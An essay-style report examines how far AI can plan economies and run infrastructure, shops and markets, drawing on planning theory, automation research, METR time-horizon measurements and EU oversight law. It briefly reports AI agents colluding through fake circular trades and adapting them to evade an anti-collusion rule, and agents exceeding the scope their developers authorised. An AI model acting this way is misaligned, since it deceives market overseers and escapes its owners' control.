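A plan that only has to balance inputs and outputs is fairly easy to compute. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, solved the input-output equations for invented economies with up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. Each good needed between 500 and 2,000 others, and an ordinary desktop computer took less than 20 seconds. A real economy has far more goods. But if 12 million goods each need 100 inputs, each round of an iterative solution takes 1.2 billion multiplications,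 and 50 rounds take 60 billion, which a modern machine with enough memory can do in minutes.

Finding the best plan is much harder than the input-output calculation, which assumes that planners already know what households should get and that there is only one way to make each good. To compare products and methods, a planner has to solve an optimisation problem. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, estimates how long this would take. Shalizi started from a count of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983. Good software could handle a linear programme of that size in a few minutes, but he generously assumed one second.

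A coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 12 million products, a thousand locations would make 12 billion variables. The best guaranteed bound on solving time grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of variables. Under that bound, a thousand times as many variables take 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long, which turns one second into about a thousand years. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little time, and computing only the prices, as Lange's followers might hope to do, is as hard as computing the whole plan.

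The thousand-year figure is a warning rather than a forecast, because the formula gives an upper limit for any linear programme. Planning an economy may be easier than that worst case, since most goods need only a few others as direct inputs. Shalizi doubts that the problem splits into separate parts, because every industry competes for the same workers. He adds that if planners split it and had each computer work mostly independently, each part would look a lot like a firm, and the mismatches between the parts would look a lot like a market.

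The planning problem is harder when plants and equipment can't be divided. Linear programming assumes that half a factory makes half the output, but a nearly empty flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk still needs a crew and fuel. In the two-good economy, suppose good 2 comes from plants that each make up to 50 units. Making 80 units takes two plants, and the planner has to decide whether the last 30 justify the second one. Shalizi notes that no general method solves problems like this efficiently. Grid operators handle them every day when they choose which power plants to start, but a national plan would involve vastly more such choices.

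Most of the progress in computing economic plans has come from faster computers and better solvers. AI might suggest good starting points, although learned components added little to the best-documented controller in the 2026 power-grid challenge. Computation is no longer a serious obstacle to finding a plan that balances, but it is still an obstacle to finding the best possible plan.

### Gathering the information

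Keeping the table of input requirements accurate is the hard part. Suppose engineers find a way to make each unit of good 1 with 0.2 units of good 2 instead of 0.4. The required output then falls from 105 to about 95 units of good 1, and from 80 to about 55 units of good 2. A computer can recalculate these totals instantly, but a planner who hasn't heard of the improvement will order about 25 unnecessary units of good 2. Real factories also use different proportions at different scales, substitute one material for another and change suppliers.

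Samothrakis would have factories report every day. A cheese factory's manager, for example, would say how much milk it needs to make one, two and three pounds of cheese, and software would fit a curve to the answers. Households would report their needs too, and the computer would recalculate the plan each night. Chile attempted something similar in the early 1970s with Project Cybersyn, which used near-real-time reports from industry to detect problems. Pinochet's coup ended the project before anyone could learn how well it would have worked.

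AI could help more with the information problem than with computation, because it can learn from material that nobody has put into a table. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) develop this case most fully in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They start from the idea that an organisation should put knowledge and decisions in the same place. In a café chain, for example, if only the local manager knows that a football match doubles demand for sandwiches, head office does best to let her place the orders. If an AI system can learn the pattern from till records and the fixture list, head office can place the orders itself.

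In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, AI shifts control to the centre in two ways. It turns a local manager's knowledge into something she can transfer or head office can own, and it lets head office process far more data. The benefit is larger when data from one branch help to run another. They predict bigger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and consider the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

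Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the direction of the effect in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at head office, which understands marketing and supply chains, while the local branch follows a manual. An AI system that can forecast demand and manage stock might let the café manager leave the chain and run her own business. Goldfarb adds that head office may have no special access to generative AI, because it has spread quickly and 40% of American adults under 65 were using it by late 2024. He also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

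His doubt about that last step seems right. A large firm plans its own operations, but it buys supplies and sells products at prices that come from outside. Mises made this point about state-owned companies, which he thought could keep sensible accounts only because private markets surrounded them. If AI helps a chain run 5,000 cafés from one office, that is evidence about planning inside a market, not about what would happen if the same office also had to decide what coffee, rent and wages were worth.

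California's electricity market shows how planning and prices can work together. One solver does the computation, but much of its information comes from the power plants' owners, who lose money if they get their offers badly wrong. Without the owners, the solver could still run, but it would lose one of its best sources of data.

Some of Hayek's successors make a stronger claim. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) states that without private ownership and free enterprise, the necessary information cannot come into existence. Nobody knows whether a new kind of café will succeed until somebody risks money on opening one, and training AI on records of existing cafés doesn't remove that uncertainty. But a planner could also pay for experiments, so the claim depends on whether state managers would try as many new things as owners do and close the failures as quickly.

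AI may also make the planner's job harder, because firms can use it too. A firm with good AI can redesign its products, switch suppliers and change its prices far more often than one that relies on monthly meetings, so the planner's records go out of date sooner. Firms can also use AI to predict what the planner will do and act first. If the planner's software gets better at forecasting firms while the firms' software gets better at reacting to the planner, the planner may stay as far behind as before or fall further behind.

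German petrol stations are a small example, since some changed prices much more often after apparently adopting pricing software. But the argument is weaker against a planner that owns the firms and chooses their software. It is also weaker for products like bread and electricity, because total demand for them is fairly steady even when individual sellers behave unpredictably. Samothrakis limits his plan to necessities for this kind of reason, and leaves scarce goods and most new products to the market.

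### Getting truthful reports

Suppose a factory can make 100 tractors a month. If its manager reports this, the planners will set a target of 100, and any breakdown will get her into trouble. If she reports 80, she can meet the target easily. Managers who need steel have the opposite incentive and ask for more than they need. A computer that combines thousands of such reports will produce a precise plan based on false figures for what factories can make and what they need.

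Hayek raised this problem against Lange's scheme. According to Kochanowicz, Hayek asked what would motivate managers to follow the board's rules, and argued that checking their calculations would require a huge number of inspectors. To catch a manager who chose an expensive method, an inspector would also have to work out what the cheaper methods would have cost.

Economists have designed rules that reward honesty in some settings, so Shalizi's claim that there is no good mathematical way of dealing with lies to planners is a little too strong. Suppose two factories want the same machine, which is worth 100 to the first and 70 to the second. The planners give the machine to the factory that reports the higher value, and charge that factory the value the other reported. If both report honestly, the first factory pays 70 and gains 30. Reporting 200 would not change what it pays, and reporting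 60 would lose it the machine. The second factory could win by reporting 110, but it would then pay 100 for a machine worth 70 to it.

Such rules work only if managers care about the payments, which brings back something close to profit, and they can fail if the factories collude. AI would help check reports, for instance by comparing a factory's reported output with its electricity use. It would also help the factories, whose agents could write consistent false reports or arrange trades that look genuine. In the simulated coffee market, two GPT-6 Astra agents arranged circular trades that looked genuine and adapted them to the rule meant to stop them. Whether AI makes factories report more honestly overall therefore depends on who has the better system and data, and there is little reason to expect AI to remove the obstacle.

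### Choosing the goal

An optimiser needs a number to maximise. A firm can use profit to work out how many extra nappies it would have to sell to make up for selling one fewer towel. Planners of an entire economy cannot use profit in the same way, because they set the prices that determine it. They have to decide directly how many nappies a towel is worth, and do the same for millions of other goods.

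Kantorovich avoided the question of what to produce by assuming that planners had already fixed the proportions of goods, such as three nappies for every towel, and wanted as many complete sets as possible. But somebody has to choose those proportions. Voters could debate a summary of the plan, with totals for areas such as health and housing. Officials would then fill in the details, and Shalizi argues that those details depend on values as much as the totals do. A dictator would do no better, because no one person has opinions about 12 million products.

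AI could do some of this work by interviewing every citizen, as Claude interviewed the participants in Project Deal, and estimating their preferences for goods they had never thought about. Samothrakis suggests learning people's needs from their purchases, along with questions and votes. But purchases are a biased guide, because a rich household that buys three cars would appear to need cars more than a poor household that buys none. How to correct for this is a political choice, and so is Samothrakis's measure of success, which scores a plan by its worst-supplied good for any group of citizens. That measure protects people from going without necessities, but improving the supply of anything except the worst-supplied good does not raise the score.

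People also change their minds once they see the results. Markets provide constant feedback, since unsold goods pile up and popular ones run out. Shalizi considers this feedback one of the main strengths of markets and knows of no other feedback mechanism as rich and easy to use. He also points out that markets have a built-in goal, because they give more weight to the wishes of people with more money. AI can help people express their preferences and see the consequences of a plan, but it cannot tell them whose preferences should count for more.

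### The June 2026 planning simulation

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with markets in a computer simulation. Each simulated economy has 150 industries, 140 firms and ten regions. The planner receives household demand figures with an average error of about 3%, solves the input-output equations, and gives priority to essential industries. In the ordinary market, firms adjust their output and prices over ten periods. A third system, the "meta-market", adds smoother prices and larger reserves.

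A separate program then scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption, pollution and administrative cost. Lower scores are better. The program combines these scores using 25 sets of weights, so that the result doesn't depend on one opinion of what matters most.

| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, 10 main economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
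| Average loss, 5 held-out economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Unmet essential demand in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner beat the meta-market in all 15 economies under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero also searched for conditions that would make the planner lose, such as cyberattacks, corruption and bad data, but found none, though the search tried only 18 steps for each type of economy. The planner also won in all 100 further economies.

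This is weak evidence for planning, as the paper itself explains, because each firm starts in a random industry and can never move to another. The chance that all 140 firms miss a given industry is (149/150)^140, or about 39%, and in one typical economy 61 of the 150 industries had no firm at all. In a real market, if nobody sold bread, someone would open a bakery. The planned economy had no such gaps because the planner set a production target for every industry.

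The scoring also favours the planner. It compares the planner's total output with household demand, although industries need part of that output as inputs. In the two-good economy, it would compare all 105 units of good 1 with the 60 that households want, even though industries need the other 45. The program fixes the planner's violations of citizens' rights at zero, so no test could find any. The simulated market cannot give priority to essential goods, whereas real governments often combine markets with emergency reserves or rationing.

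Of the four obstacles, the simulation mainly tests computation. The planner receives the correct input table and the factories' true capacities, so the simulation leaves out most of Hayek's problem. A separate experiment on reporting found no benefit from exaggerating needs, but it assumed an auditor who could not be bribed and already had a good estimate of each true need. The planner is also a single central program, although the title includes the word "polycentric", which describes systems with many partly independent centres of decision. Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer version in which planner and firms use the same technology, firms can enter empty industries, and each participant has only the information it would have in reality.

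### The AI Economist

A government can also influence an economy by setting rules and letting people make their own decisions. Governing an economy this way takes much less information than operating it directly. A tax office doesn't have to know which workers are good carpenters, because the carpenters know that themselves and respond to the tax.

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues tested whether AI could learn to set such rules. Their simulated workers move around a small map, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Some are better builders than others, and work reduces every worker's well-being. At the start of each tax year, an AI policymaker sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulator shares the revenue equally among the workers. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, the workers to maximise their own well-being and the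 policymaker to maximise a goal that the researchers chose, such as equality multiplied by productivity.

It is difficult for the policymaker and the workers to learn together because each side keeps changing what the other should do. If the policymaker raises the top rate, skilled builders may work less, and the policymaker then has to learn from incomes that its own decision has changed. The researchers dealt with this partly by letting the workers learn under a range of tax rates before the policymaker began to optimise them.

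In a very simple economy, the AI policymaker found the tax rates that economic theory recommends. In the larger simulation, its taxes balanced equality and productivity better than no taxes, a version of the US federal schedule, or a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. A 2020 version of the paper reported a 16% improvement. It also reported an experiment in which paid human participants played a simplified game under the different tax systems. In that game, the AI's taxes balanced equality and productivity only about as well as the Saez formula, but they did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

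The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income. Suppose the first 20 coins are tax-free, the next 40 are taxed at 60%, and anything above that at 10%. A worker who earns 60 coins in each of two years pays 24 coins a year, or 48 in total. One who earns 20 coins and then 100 has the same total income but pays only 28. The AI's taxes outperformed the alternatives despite this behaviour, which is good evidence that a learned policy can account for some strategic responses.

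The simulation had only four or ten workers, and none of them could emigrate, hire an accountant or vote the policymaker out. The policymaker could also observe how they adapted to its taxes over a huge number of simulated years. A real government can change its tax code perhaps once a year, and it cannot rerun the year to see what a different rate would have done. The government would also have to train the policy on a model of its own population, so gathering information would still be an obstacle even though it would no longer be telling anyone what to produce.

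## What breadth of capability the cases require

Adjusting two valves in a chemical plant and setting taxes in a simulated economy have little in common except that both use a control loop. The table compares all nine cases using the same five questions.

| Case | What the AI decides, and how fast | Who sets the goal | Feedback | Outside the operating envelope | Who stops and repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
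| Cooling and chemical plants | Set points and valves, every few minutes | Owner | Fast and metered | Fixed rules or manual control take over | Plant staff |
| Power grids | Output and switching, mostly by conventional software, from milliseconds to days | Grid operator, under regulators' rules | Fast but incomplete | Equipment disconnects, sometimes in a cascade | Control rooms and repair crews |
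| Telecom and cloud | Diagnosis and repair of faults, in minutes | Network or cloud company | Fast but easy to misread | Rollback, or a fault that sustains itself | Engineers |
| Robotaxis and air traffic | Driving, in fractions of a second; instructions to aircraft only in tests | Passengers and companies, within regulators' limits | Fast on position, slow on rare accidents | A car can stop, an airliner cannot | Remote and road staff; controllers |
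| Trading and pricing | Orders in milliseconds, prices in minutes or days | Traders and shops | Fast on profit, poor on harm to others | Halts, or trades that are hard to reverse | Firms, exchanges and regulators |
| Real shops and cafés | Stock, prices and staffing, over minutes to months | Owner | Slow, with many causes mixed together | The agent often carries on | Owner and staff |
| Simulated companies | Prices, stock and spending, by the day or week | Researchers | Exact on cash, late on causes | Bankruptcy | Researchers |
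| Markets of agents | Offers and purchases, message by message | Each agent's owner | Clear on price, poor on what others got | The agent may accept a bad or dishonest deal | Market organiser |
| Whole economies | Production targets or taxes, in simulations | Government or researchers | Slow and open to false reports | Shortages, or people avoiding the rules | Government and firms |

The speed of a decision is a poor guide to how broad an AI's abilities must be to make it. Relays and exchanges make some of the fastest decisions in the table with some of the narrowest software, because people could specify the right decision in advance. Choosing a café's menu can wait until tomorrow, but it takes broader abilities because nobody has reduced the choice to a formula.

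Feedback is a better guide to how much breadth a job requires. Narrow controllers do well where an instrument measures success within minutes, while general-purpose agents struggle where results arrive late and have many possible causes. The simulated companies complicate this pattern, since a fixed set of rules beat every model at NovaMind, though the people who designed the rules knew the market. A job that seems to need broad judgement can therefore mainly need a few good decisions, applied consistently.

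### Joining many narrow systems

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the habit of picturing very advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He proposed thinking of it as a collection of services that each perform a task. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could keep extending its range. The collection as a whole would have general ability, but no single service would need it. *Reframing Superintelligence* describes the possible result as "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks".

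Power grids are the best evidence for this view. A relay disconnects a damaged line, a governor steadies the frequency, and a solver sets each plant's output. None of them can do another's job. The controller from the 2026 grid challenge also combined several narrow methods and gained little from learning.

The difficulty comes from interactions between components. Ten services form 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 100 services form 4,950. In the AWS outage and the Iberian blackout, devices that each followed their own rules together made the failure worse. Engineers can add a service to monitor the others, but it needs responses to combinations that nobody has listed, and by Ashby's law it cannot compensate for responses it lacks.

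A shop is an even harder case for Drexler's view. A developer could build separate programs for forecasting sales, setting prices and drawing up rotas. These wouldn't cover a customer who asks to lock in the price of onions for January, an employee who keeps arriving late, or two visitors who want to pay while the manager is offline. Each of these problems is easy enough to automate once somebody has thought of it, but new ones keep arising.

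Since 2019, general-purpose models have made it possible for developers to give one model different instructions and tools instead of training a new model for each task. The merchandise agent in Project Vend, for example, had a narrow role but ran on a general model. Drexler's division into services may therefore survive even if most of the services run on general models. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, a weakness that separate programs might avoid.

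### People and unforeseen problems

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic argument that automation still needs general ability. Designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them still leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are often the hardest, and the operator now gets less practice at them.

Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explains why taking over from an automated system is difficult. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may overshoot the target as a beginner would. Knowledge of the process fades too, and people who learn it only in a classroom may never understand it well. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. In some plants, manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it, but someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't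 have that time.

Having a person watch the automation doesn't solve this. Citing studies of attention, Bainbridge reports that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

A good controller can also hide a fault. Suppose a tank starts to leak, and the leak grows by 1 litre a minute every hour. The controller opens the inlet further to hold the level steady. If the inlet can supply an extra 30 litres a minute, the level looks normal for 30 hours, then starts to fall because the inlet can't open any further. A person filling the tank by hand would probably have noticed the leak on the first day. Bainbridge proposes that the automation report unusual movements of its own controls as well as bad readings.

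Engineers recovered from the AWS outage without an established procedure, which is strong evidence for her argument. So is the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, when robotaxis requested help faster than people could give it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and argues that variation in how people work is indispensable, because few of the usual safety measures would work without it. The British air traffic controllers who compare their tools when one looks wrong are a good example.

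The hardest cases for this view are failures that happen too fast for anyone to help. No person could do a protective relay's job. Bainbridge accepts this. She says a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. People also misjudge unfamiliar faults, as Knight Capital's staff did when their attempted repair spread the problem to seven more servers.

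Her argument shows that somebody or something must handle what the designers missed, but not that it must be a person. A general-purpose model does not get bored, and its skills don't fade from lack of practice. But so far such models have done worst on unfamiliar faults, as in the SREGym cloud tests. Those tests included few such faults and used models that are now old, so newer models should be tested on unfamiliar faults rather than assumed to fail.

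An AI can also keep the cases it handles well and pass the rest to people. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) analyses this arrangement mathematically. Passing on every task satisfies the owner's quality requirement but automates nothing. With enough expert evaluations, the proposed method looks at the rules the owner is considering for which tasks to pass on, and finds the one that automates the most work while meeting the requirement. The paper also proves that even more flexible methods cannot fundamentally reduce the number of evaluations needed. An owner who wants to hand over more work safely therefore needs people to do a certain amount of checking first, and may need them to repeat it when the work changes.

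### One weak step

Economists have a different reason to doubt that ability at most tasks is enough. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential. In a simple version, total output is

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. They set σ below 1, which makes each task a "weak link". If σ is ½, the formula becomes *Y* = 1 ÷ (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …).

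Suppose ten tasks each have an output of 10, and total output is 1 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, or 1 ÷ (10 × 0.1) = 1. If machines make the output of five tasks unlimited, the total rises only to 2. With nine unlimited tasks it reaches 10, and it can go no higher until someone improves the tenth. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive.

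*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together to get the quality of the result. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A shop that does ten tasks at 95% quality gets a result of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, while one that does nine perfectly and the tenth at 50% gets 50%.

Their model also explains why partial automation can make people more valuable. A worker with ten hours for five tasks can spend two hours on each. If machines take over four of them, all ten hours go to the fifth, and its quality rises. Better work on that task is also worth more when the other four are done well. So the effect of automating one task depends on which others a machine already does, and a firm may do best to automate several together. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the share of tasks AI can do will overstate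 how many workers it displaces.

The AI-run businesses fit this argument well. One agent could program an iPhone app but not advertise it, and another had a stocked and staffed shop that could not take a payment.

However, owners can often work around a weak step. They can hire someone to do it, as Luna did with shop assistants, or redesign the system so that the step is no longer needed. The builders of driverless metros put up walls to keep pedestrians off the track, so the trains did not need to be able to avoid them. A weak step therefore limits how much a system can do unattended more than it limits how much AI can contribute.

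Redesign can be slow and expensive. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied how the American telephone company AT&T replaced the operators who connected calls. Automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, and connecting calls was hard to automate on its own because it interacted with so many other tasks. An office could face the same difficulty if an AI can do one employee's job but everyone else's work depends on how that employee does it.

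### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

Broad ability is of little use to an owner if it is unreliable. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, explains the best-known measure of how long a task a model can complete. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which are largely in software, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. AI agents then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

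A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. A thermostat can run for years, but each of its decisions is trivial. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Reordering milk every day is likewise a short task repeated. Turning around a failing café is one long task because each decision depends on the results of earlier ones.

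Most owners would want better odds than 50%. If an agent fails at a constant rate as it works, its chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an *h* of 289 minutes for that model. Its 80% horizon should then be 289 × log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 = 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives later values from METR's newer set of tasks, which show the same kind of gap between the predicted and measured 80% horizons.

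| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failures were constant | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older tasks | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, newer tasks | about 294 | about 95 | about 49 |
| GPT-5.2, newer tasks | about 354 | about 114 | about 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer tasks | about 720 | about 232 | about 70 |

Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 20% of the older 27-minute tasks, compared with the roughly 6% expected at a constant failure rate. One likely reason is that failures cluster in particular tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

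Trying again won't help with a task the agent always fails, so a business that needs that task every week will fail at it every week. But its owner can find out which tasks the agent always fails and give them to someone else, which would be impossible if failures were random.

### The newest measurements and their limits

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand and come without a margin of error, so they are best treated as approximate.

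Past estimates have had very wide margins of error. The newsletter Understanding AI noted a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous tasks. Estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The tasks also leave out much of what makes complex systems difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites limitations that METR itself had listed: no tasks involve other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. A market or a shop presents all three difficulties. METR warns that its horizons are closer to what a new hire can do than to what an experienced employee can do in a familiar job.

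The November update tested judgement more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Like running a café, both tasks lack an automatic check that would alert the model to a mistake, though they have little else in common with it.

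AI agents do worse on real work than their benchmark time horizons suggest. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, 33 to 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates.

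Part of this gap comes from how people estimate task length. Naam notes that an expert may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR hires. Accounting for that difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. OpenAI's figures support the claims that agents are improving quickly and that benchmarks overstate what they can do unattended.

### A thousand actions in a row

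Small failure rates add up over a long job. If an agent gets each action right 99.9% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that 1,000 actions all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A shop manager who makes 40 decisions a day reaches 1,000 in 25 days.

Fixing mistakes can help as much as making fewer of them. If the same agent notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.01% of its actions leave lasting damage, and its chance of getting through 1,000 actions without lasting damage rises to 90%. A cooling controller can tolerate many slightly wrong settings because it measures again a few minutes later and can adjust them. An agent that sells stock below cost or deletes a database may be unable to undo the mistake.

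Showing that an agent is this reliable takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 actions, an owner would need to see about 3,000 actions in a row without a failure. For a failure rate below one in 100,000, the owner would need to see about 300,000. Both figures assume that future actions will resemble those in the test, which is a poor assumption when customers are looking for weaknesses in the agent.

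Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has measured time horizons at 95% or 99%. METR replies on its website that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that one faulty task could distort the result. Extending the curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two newer values to 99% gives a horizon of less than a minute. This is a rough extrapolation well beyond the data, but it shows that a model with a long 50% horizon can still be limited to very short tasks at the reliability a power grid needs.

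### Authority, liability and repair

Even an agent that never made a mistake could act only if someone gave it access to the controls and the authority to use them. For example, a program that spotted Spanish power plants missing their reactive-power targets could not have fined them. In 2026, AI agents exceeded the scope their developers had authorised, which gives owners a reason to restrict agents' access.

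The agent's owner, its developer or an insurer also has to pay when things go wrong. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomy will not by itself persuade companies to hand over control. That seems reasonable, since a manager accountable for losses cares more about the worst week than the average one.

Physical repair is a simpler obstacle. Better robots would help, though they would also need maintenance. Bainbridge mentions that owners may decide some jobs aren't worth automating, and that the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with no human involved.

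Laws can also require people to oversee AI systems. The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The makers of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation using it must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

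These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

The oversight the Act requires depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, and a person does not have to approve every action. A relay-like controller that acts within a second could therefore comply if people set its limits and can switch it off. A program that only saves energy in a cooling plant may not count as a safety component. Bainbridge's evidence on attention raises a harder problem, because a company could appoint a trained overseer who has a stop button but can no longer tell when to press it.

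### Forecasts of longer autonomous work

If a model can complete a 40-hour task half the time, and that task length doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a 2,000-hour working year after about 5.6 doublings, or 20 months, in mid-2028. Models would reach an 80% success rate at that length about nine to twelve months later if the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as it was for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If each doubling took a year instead, even the 50% horizon would not reach a working year until 2032.

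The fast forecasts assume that AI will speed up its own development. In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but was not confident about this. Zvi concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, less than a year away.

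Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. The study also found that AI mainly assisted Anthropic's researchers rather than working alone. Agents at OpenAI rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI speeds up research more strongly than the claim that AI can do research without people.

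The slow forecasts assume that weak links limit growth. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues historical patterns, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, because automation may come much earlier than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also identifies weak links as the main source of disagreement. Past data cannot settle this disagreement because no earlier machine could attempt so many of the remaining tasks.

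Longer horizons would remove some of the obstacles in the nine cases. An agent that can keep track of a month-long project should remember its attendance policy, learn from last week's bread order and stick with an investment despite bad early results. It should also cope better with an outage in which each repair exposes another fault. Longer horizons would help less against customers who try to cheat the agent, because METR's standard tasks contained no opponents. They would not solve the problems of missing sensors, factory managers who report dishonestly, or deciding how many nappies a towel is worth.
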